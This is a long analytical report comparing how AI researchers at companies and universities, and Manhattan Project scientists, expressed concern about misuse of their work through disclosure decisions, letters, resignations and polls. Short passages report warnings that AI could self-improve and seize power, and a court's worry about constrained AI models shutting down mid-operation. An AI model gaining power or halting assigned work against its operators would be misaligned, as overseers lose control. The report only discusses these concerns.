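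Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. In July it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*). On 30 November it published findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption. These included a proposed attack that would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use.

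The two companies made the December decision after consulting the US government closely about what to disclose and when. According to Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified American systems and intercepts foreign communications, had also told AI labs to halt such research. The companies' silence is therefore weaker evidence of what they would have chosen on their own.

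Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), commented on 4 December, after the government had revealed that such discoveries existed but before the companies' statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposed slowing the research itself, partly because rivals could make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her on this point the next day. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

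Other experts objected to the official response. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian said that telling labs to stop was unwise and would not work. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and complained that the people who could explain the danger were staying quiet. The security specialist Bruce Schneier had heard that OpenAI was telling its researchers to avoid cryptography. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) predicted that this would help "for a few months", until open models caught up.

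Some academics had begun to organise before the announcement. The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on how to disclose a break in a cryptographic system and communicate with the people affected. Of its 21 members, 19 have posts at universities or public research institutes, and none lists Anthropic or OpenAI as an employer. In early December its website still described its first statement as forthcoming. One member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, had urged researchers to test existing systems with advanced AI before attackers did (Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability*).

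These few reactions don't show a clear divide between universities and companies. Goldwasser and the two labs all supported withholding dangerous details and continuing the research, while the strongest pressure to stop came from a government agency.

### Commercial interest and concern about misuse

Keeping weights private protects a frontier lab's sales and makes the model harder to misuse. Outsiders who see only the decision can't tell which reason mattered more, and the lab's managers may not know either. Amodei rejected the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. Masnick was unconvinced and argued that the company's proposals would ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

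Supporters of releasing weights have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, Microsoft rents out computers that can run them, and university researchers can publish more papers if they have weights to study. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but discounting only the frontier labs' arguments as self-serving would be inconsistent.

A decision is better evidence of a lab's motives when concern about misuse and commercial interest favor different choices. If a lab gave up a profitable product because criminals might use it, concern about misuse would be the more likely explanation. Mandatory testing of closed models comes closer to this case than secrecy about weights does, because Anthropic would have to pay for tests of its own models. But a rich company can afford testing more easily than a start-up can, so the rule might also protect it from competition.

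Comparing decisions within one company also helps, because its owners and business model stay much the same. Anthropic published its attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened cipher, but withheld its methods when the weakness affected cryptography in everyday use. A general wish to keep discoveries from competitors would not explain that difference. The danger to users would, but so would pressure from the NSA or fear of blame if someone used the published method to rob a bank.

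## Staff letters, refusals and resignations over how AI is used

Employees who object to their company's decisions sometimes sign letters, refuse work or resign, and university researchers have also organised protests. These acts are good evidence of conviction when people lose a salary, a promotion or a research partner as a result. Unlike a survey, though, a letter doesn't record the views of people who disagree with it.

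### What a count of signatures can show

In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME, which saw a copy, put this at about 5% of the laboratory's staff, which implies a workforce of about 4,000. It is tempting to conclude that at least 5% of the staff agreed with the letter, but the share who sign depends on three things:

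s = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Here s is the share who sign, a is the share who agree with the letter, p is the chance that someone who agrees will sign, and q is the chance that someone who doesn't fully agree will sign.

If 200 of 4,000 staff signed a letter, the share who agreed with it could be higher or lower than 5%. If 40% agreed, 160 of those 1,600 people might have signed, along with 40 of the other 2,400. If only 3% agreed, all 120 of them might have signed, along with 80 colleagues who had doubts.

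People who agree with a staff letter may not sign it because they never see it, fear for their jobs or think one of its demands goes too far. Others sign out of loyalty to a colleague, or before hearing the company's side. A Google spokesman said most of the signatures in a 2018 protest came before the company could explain the work, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

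The percentage of staff who signed also depends on which workforce is counted. DeepMind's headcount includes lawyers and recruiters. If it had 2,500 researchers and 180 of them signed, the share among researchers would be 7.2%. Nobody circulated the same letter at a university, so there is no comparable figure for academics.

### Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, whose analysis of drone footage could have improved the targeting of strikes. More than 4,000 signed a petition asking the company to leave the project and never build "technology for war", according to The Week's *Project Maven*. Google replied that its part was "non-offensive" and used open-source object-recognition software. Several employees resigned.

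About 400 academics and other researchers published a letter supporting the staff. Fortune (2018) reported that they warned of "a dangerous alliance" between one country's military and companies that held vast amounts of personal data. They therefore feared misuse by a government with a company's help. Not all of them were AI researchers. In *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, Casilli (2018), a sociologist, describes signing at a colleague's invitation.

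Google chose not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it said it would still work with the military. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. The protest therefore moved the work to other companies but may not have reduced it.

Google's parent company then employed about 85,000 people, so the petition's signatories were also about 5% of the workforce. Their protest succeeded, while the DeepMind staff's 2024 protest did not, so the share of staff who sign can't by itself explain whether a protest succeeds.

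### The KAIST boycott

In March 2018, 57 professors in 30 countries threatened to boycott KAIST, a leading South Korean research university. Unlike Google's staff, they were protesting against an institution that did not employ them. KAIST had opened a centre for AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), the professors said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until Shin promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

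Korean media had reported that the centre was working on armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. Shin said he was "saddened" by the boycott threat and denied any such plans. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, he said the centre's subjects were logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. After he gave the promise, the organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, called off the boycott.

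The centre stayed open, though the headline of Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* credits the professors with ending a weapons project. If Shin's denial was true, no such project existed, and the professors won a public promise instead.

Those who made the threat risked little, because none of them worked in South Korea and they stood to lose only their dealings with one university. A Korean professor who relied on KAIST's laboratories would have risked much more. The list of signatories also looks more purely academic than it was. It gives Geoffrey Hinton's employer as the University of Toronto, but he also worked at Google, which was still part of Project Maven.

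### DeepMind's letter and Google's pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders got a promise that nobody would use its technology for military work or surveillance. By 2024, according to TIME, Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry.

The signatories of the 2024 letter asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent such access in future. They wrote that the letter was not about any particular conflict, but they included links to reports that Israel was using AI for surveillance and to choose targets in Gaza.

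Google said its Israeli contract did not cover military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms. But several employees told TIME that Google could see little of what government customers did with its services, which would make those terms hard to enforce. Three months after the staff letter, Google had met none of the demands.

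In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its published principles. An employee who joined because of the pledge could now be in conflict with Google without having changed her views.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

By early 2026, the US Defense Department was using Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The department wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

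Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the exceptions on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them reliable. Someone who opposes them on principle would therefore agree with Anthropic only while the models remain unreliable.

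Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic's restrictions were wider and also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives for the sake of ideology. When the talks failed, the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies.

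The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

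Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It kept its limits after the government threatened the designation, so commercial interest alone does not explain its refusal well. Still, refusing may have won it some customers, since OpenAI faced a boycott of ChatGPT after signing its own Pentagon deal.

### Protests at Google and OpenAI

Staff at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI sided with it in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March. When it had about 450, almost 400 were from Google and about half were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anonymity lowers the risk of signing,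 which makes a signature weaker evidence of conviction but also lets frightened people take part.

More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits, The Decoder reported. Dean then joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI. Someone could hold that view without worrying about weapons.

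OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

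In April, Google was negotiating a similar agreement. Hundreds of its AI researchers urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to the organisers of a letter reported in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google still signed the agreement, which allows its models to be used for "any lawful purpose". The contract says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this wording placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

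The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the Maven total, from a workforce that had roughly doubled. The drop doesn't prove Google's staff had become less worried. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former employee who said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also weakened workers' bargaining power. A current DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had never heard of the letter.

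Alex Turner, a research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, describes his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over the company's current military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In October, the BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

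Others are trying to form a union. On 12 November, two British unions asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, which would cover about 1,000 staff (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives the number as 1,200 and expects a vote soon. Unlike a letter, a ballot would have a known electorate and count the people who vote no. But staff would be voting on whether to recognise a union, so someone might vote yes for better pay or no because she dislikes unions, whatever she thinks of military AI.

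### AI targeting in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's statement. Maven, which Palantir now runs, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

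The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in that strike.

If the press reports are right, the strike was a careless use of AI, so it was misuse in the broad sense but not malicious use. Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have prevented it if a person approved the target. An engineer who fears hurried approvals more than fully autonomous weapons could therefore object to military work that her company's strictest published limits allow.

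### Protests about loss of control

The largest joint statement by AI company staff in 2026 was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their main reason is that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, rather than that people could misuse it.

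At least two signatories mentioned misuse in their personal comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected the release of new models every couple of weeks to increase the consequences of both misuse and misalignment. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, wrote that AI agents can already find and exploit flaws in real software, which, without safeguards, could enable large-scale cyberattacks. Someone worried only about criminal misuse could therefore have signed, but it is unclear from the total number of signatories how many such people did.

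Signing was probably also safer than signing a letter against a military contract. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so a junior researcher at one of their companies who signed was publicly agreeing with her bosses. Many of those who signed the employees' letter on California's SB 1047 had contradicted their bosses.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was also mainly about loss of control. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that he predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. A criminal could direct such a system, but Coxon was warning about what the AI itself could do and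 objecting to the race to build it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). A tally of "safety resignations" would miss Hubinger, who did not resign when he wrote this. It would also group Coxon with Liguori, although she left over contracts that already existed.

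### What researchers in each sector can do

| Action | Company researcher | University researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott | Can rarely refuse to deal with her employer's customers | Can stop working with another institution |
| Refuse money or work | Can ask for another project, but a manager may say no | Can turn down a grant, though her students may lose funding |
| Sign a letter | May risk her job or promotion if it criticises her employer | Risks little if she has tenure, more if she does not |
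| Leak | May have seen contracts or unreleased models, but risks dismissal and a lawsuit | Seldom knows anything secret about a company's customers |
| Leave | Loses her salary and perhaps shares, but takes her skills to a rival | Gives up a post that may be hard to replace |

Company staff have more occasions to protest because their employers sell AI to armies and police forces. A professor may be just as worried but have no contract to object to. Comparing the number of protests in each sector would therefore overstate how worried company researchers are relative to academics.

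Academics have greater freedom, but they may not use it. Turner tried to mobilise prominent researchers at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI while the Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic. His account, which gives only his side, includes a section headed "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI".

### Legal limits on speaking out

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about the risks their companies created. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them enough, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of AI's risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to provide anonymous ways to report concerns and not to punish staff who went public after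 other routes failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering so few details that outsiders could not tell whether the agreements were hiding something serious or there was little more to tell.

California has since partly met these demands. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier-company employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would give little help to an engineer who considers a legal Pentagon contract harmful. It also does not cover going to a newspaper.

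British law protects DeepMind's London staff when they report crimes, breaches of legal duties, or dangers to health or safety. A lawful military contract does not fit easily into these categories. The union's supporters therefore want a contractual right to refuse work on ethical grounds, including work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

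Government researchers face tighter limits. American federal employees can report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public safety, but the law does not protect them if they give classified information to the press. To be protected, they must take it to an inspector general or another authorised recipient, and the public may never hear of it. Secrecy likewise kept Leo Szilard's 1945 petition on the atomic bomb from the public. Federal employees also have no right to strike. The lack of open letters from AI researchers at the weapons laboratories is therefore very weak evidence that they are content with how the government uses their work.

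## Nuclear physicists and the bomb, 1944 to 1954

AI researchers at universities and companies are hard to compare because they differ in pay, specialism and much else. The laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, are easier to compare. The US Army paid for all the main ones, many of the scientists had trained at the same universities, and many had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Yet in 1945, most of the open dissent over using the bomb came from one laboratory in Chicago.

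The dissenters objected to their own government using the weapon as its makers intended, and were not worried about criminals or a foreign army. Such use would not count as misuse under the definition Shah and colleagues use for AI.

### Chicago and Los Alamos

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, had to show that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and work out how to make plutonium. It achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942. A plant at Hanford, in Washington State, later produced the plutonium, while Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. Universities ran both the Met Lab and Los Alamos under government contracts, so a survey that sorted scientists by type of employer would have put scientists at both in the same category.

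By 1945 the two laboratories had very different workloads. The Met Lab had largely solved its main problems, and its staff had begun to discuss the postwar world, as Byers (2002) recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*. Los Alamos was racing to finish the weapon. The physicist Richard Feynman later told the BBC that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

The timing of the dissent fits this difference. The Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* dates the first doubts among small groups at Chicago to early 1945. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* (2016) places the start of dissent after the laboratory had finished its main tasks. John Simpson, a young Met Lab physicist, remembered discussions about the future from 1944 onward. He and other junior staff organised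 seminars even though the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. Secrecy was so strict that they did not know their senior colleagues James Franck and Leo Szilard were considering the same questions.

Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, headed the laboratory's chemistry division. He had joined on condition that he could give senior officials his views on the bomb's use, so his concern predated the lighter workload. According to the American Physical Society, he warned in April 1945 that the secrecy rules would "become intolerable" if they conflicted with the scientists' consciences.

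### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Met Lab, briefed its staff the next day. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he passed on the committee's conclusions, but Byers thinks he did not mention the advice to use the bomb immediately. If she is right, the Met Lab scientists were trying to influence a recommendation without knowing that the committee had already made it.

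Franck then chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against a surprise attack whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons.

If an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible, the Franck Report recommended that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the allied countries. The report argued that a surprise attack might save American lives, but other countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal to abolish the weapon.

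If no agreement was possible, they thought an early attack made even less sense. An arms race would start in earnest as soon as other countries knew that the bomb worked. The United States could increase its lead by waiting, since a second stage of production, using more abundant materials such as thorium, could supply a large stockpile in five or six years. Without an agreement, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake.

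The Franck Report of June 1945 estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the attack on Hiroshima.

Much of this was strategy rather than moral objection. Franck and his colleagues wrote that the case for delay held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". They also accepted that after a demonstration, and perhaps an ultimatum, the United States might drop the bomb on Japan if the allied countries and the American public approved. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) blames Compton for the later belief that the group opposed any atomic attack.

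Compton sent the report to Stimson and complained in a covering memo that it did not mention the lives the bomb could save. As Byers points out, Franck and colleagues had mentioned those lives, but they thought the loss of trust might outweigh them. Army censors later inked out a sentence of the report and changed its estimate of the bomb's destructive power from a million times that of a German rocket to a thousand times.

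### The Scientific Panel's reply

The Interim Committee's panel of scientific advisers consisted of Compton; Ernest Lawrence of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley; Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos; and Enrico Fermi, who had led the first chain reaction in Chicago before moving to Los Alamos. In their two-page reply of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

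The panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed. It said that those who wanted a demonstration hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken America's position in negotiations. Others, it said, wanted to save American lives and thought that using the bomb would improve international relations, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The two groups could therefore fear nuclear war equally and still disagree about how to prevent it.

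The four advisers also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Although they gave this advice, they said they had no special competence in political or military problems. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its position on 21 June, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*.

Workload does not explain the panel's view, because Compton ran the laboratory where scientists had time to think, and Fermi had spent much of the war there. But all four held senior positions in the project and had sat in on the Interim Committee's discussions. Byers also gives weight to the politics of Compton, who in 1946 proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs, when only the United States had any. None of the four knew much about the state of Japan's forces, as Oppenheimer admitted in 1954, so their judgement that a demonstration would fail rested on little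 evidence about the enemy.

### The Szilard petition

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to start atomic research, tried a more openly moral appeal. The first version of his petition, dated 3 July, asked President Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it, and *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* notes that he then softened it to attract more support. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that many people condemned Germans for not protesting the Nazis' crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence.

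The final version of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July 1945, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. A signer could still have supported the attack on Hiroshima under different conditions.

Seventy people signed, including Szilard. At most, three in ten of the roughly 225 academic staff covered by a poll that month signed, and the true share was probably lower, since some signatories were technicians or worked elsewhere. By comparison, about 5% of the workforce signed the letters at Google in 2018 and DeepMind in 2024.

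Physicists were a minority of the signatories. Nineteen signatories worked as physicists and 17 as chemists, with one person counted in both groups, and at least a dozen worked in biology or health. Los Alamos had a different mix of specialists, including explosives experts, so differences in profession rather than workload may explain some of the contrast between the laboratories.

Counting signatures also leaves out some of the best-known dissenters. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, signed the final petition. The other five, including Franck, had argued a month earlier against a surprise attack.

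The petition went through official channels, which gave the Army control over when it arrived. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. The newspaper article *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* reported that Nichols had pressed Groves about the petitions.

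Groves had also begun to look for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser and Szilard's former employer at Oxford, to ask about a meeting between Cherwell and Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). In later lists, the Army classed the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important" and gave the dates when many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signatories' job titles, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation.

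Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. Gest, one of the signers, recalls meetings there about the political effects of atomic energy in the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Oak Ridge also produced uranium for the first bomb, so dissent was not confined to sites that had finished their work. But many of the project's scientists there worked at Clinton Laboratories, an offshoot of the Chicago plutonium research, and Clinton had already completed much of its own task.

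Nobody collected signatures at Los Alamos. Edward Teller received Szilard's petition but did not circulate it, and later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. Teller told Szilard at the time that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. Few of Teller's colleagues had a chance to sign, so the lack of signatures is almost no evidence of how many agreed with Szilard.

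### The poll of Chicago scientists

The nearest thing to an opinion survey was a poll at the Met Lab. Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the chemist who directed the laboratory under him, to find out what its scientists wanted. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) describes giving the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some of their staff. Each voter put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels then destroyed the copies of the questions.

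| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bombs in the most effective military way to get a quick surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Hold an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
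| 4. Make no military use of the bombs, but demonstrate their power publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bombs as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division. The 150 voters were about two-thirds of the laboratory's remaining academic staff, which implies that about 225 people were eligible. Ptak, a bookseller who has written about the poll, puts the number at 250.

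The first three options add up to 87%, which supporters of using the bomb could cite as the share who accepted military use if Japan did not surrender. The last four add up to 85%, which opponents of an immediate attack could cite as the share who had rejected it. Gizmodo's *Take the same ethics poll* quotes Ptak's remark that the results seemed to suit whoever was interpreting them.

The main problem is that the second option was ambiguous. A "military demonstration" could mean exploding a bomb over an empty stretch of coast or destroying a naval base. Compton told Nichols that this option matched his own preference, although in June he had joined the panel in seeing no alternative to direct military use. The two views are consistent if he counted an attack on a military target as a demonstration. But some voters may have imagined an explosion over Tokyo Bay with no casualties, in which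 case Compton was claiming their support for something they might have opposed.

The poll also did not ask for second choices, so it does not show whether a scientist who voted for a demonstration in America would have preferred an immediate attack or no use at all as the alternative. No option mentioned publishing the surrender terms, which was Szilard's main condition.

Most of the Chicago staff would not have supported an immediate attack even if every eligible person who did not vote had chosen the first option. That option's share would have been 44% if 225 people were eligible, or 49% if 250 were. Nobody held a similar poll at Los Alamos, so it is impossible to say whether opinion there was different or whether people expressed it less.

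### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, quit the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, before scientists in Chicago had written their report or petition. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that he worked on the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944, Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made Rotblat fear a nuclear arms race. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project and asked to leave.

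Rotblat was also unusually well placed to leave. He reported to James Chadwick, the head of the British team, rather than to Oppenheimer. Chadwick had access to intelligence and told him the news about Germany in October 1944, earlier than many colleagues would have heard it. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen and had planned to return to Poland. He also felt a special responsibility because he had begun research on a bomb in Liverpool in 1939. A young American with the same doubts might have had worse information, and risked being drafted if he resigned.

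Rotblat later asked why other scientists had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some wanted to end the war with Japan quickly and planned to deal with the politics afterwards. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work was used. This was his impression some 40 years later, and he had not been free to discuss his own decision to leave with his colleagues at the time.

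Security officers had a thick file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that its details were false, but they still forbade him to give his real reason for leaving the Manhattan Project. He told colleagues that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. If other objectors left with a similar excuse, historians would have trouble telling them from people who left for family reasons.

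### Why the two laboratories differed

The historian Alice Kimball Smith had links to both sides of the split. She had lived at Los Alamos, where her husband worked, and later helped edit the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which members of the Chicago group founded (Nuclear Museum). Her book *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) draws on archives and interviews to follow the debates at the Met Lab (Portside). In her later chapter *Case study* (1976), she connects the change in mood at Chicago with the approaching defeat of Germany, when researchers turned from military need to the ethics of using the bomb and the control of atomic energy after the war.

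Germany's defeat explains why people reconsidered in 1945, but not why they did so more openly in Chicago. Scientists in Chicago and at Los Alamos had feared Hitler, and both laboratories had many refugees from Europe. Szilard, Teller and Eugene Wigner had grown up in Budapest. Szilard and Wigner worked in Chicago and signed the petition, while Teller worked at Los Alamos and did not sign it. Their workplaces may have influenced them, but three people are too few to separate that influence from that of their personalities.

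Workload better explains the difference between sites. A Met Lab chemist whose project was finished had evenings free for seminars, and other people were now responsible for the plutonium she had helped to produce. An engineer at Los Alamos had to make the explosives around the plutonium fire at the same instant, with a test due in July. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) adds that Chicago's scientists had more distance from their colleagues at the other sites. Even so, workload has a clearer effect on when people talk than on what they conclude, since the 23 Met Lab scientists who voted for the first option had also had time to reflect.

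Chicago's scientists also had more reason to think about peacetime, because their laboratory needed a new purpose and they wanted to free nuclear research from military secrecy. The international control that Franck and colleagues described would have left room for peaceful nuclear research. Their fear of an arms race could still be sincere, but idealistic proposals, like weapons contracts, can serve scientists' interests.

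Differences in information are a less convincing explanation. Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss technical problems fairly freely, because Oppenheimer and others had resisted the Army's attempts to keep each group from knowing what the others were doing (Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*). They therefore probably knew more about the weapon than most people in Chicago did. Scientists at both sites lacked information about policy. In May 1943, a committee discussed using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because Japan was less likely than Germany to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Arjun Makhijani interviewed veterans from both laboratories and found that they had not known about the discussion. Some of those who had joined to stop Hitler might have objected sooner if they had known.

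Secrecy could provoke dissent too. The Met Lab chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, recalled colleagues asking whom the secrecy was directed against, since Japan could do little with the news that a bomb existed (The Nation (2025)).

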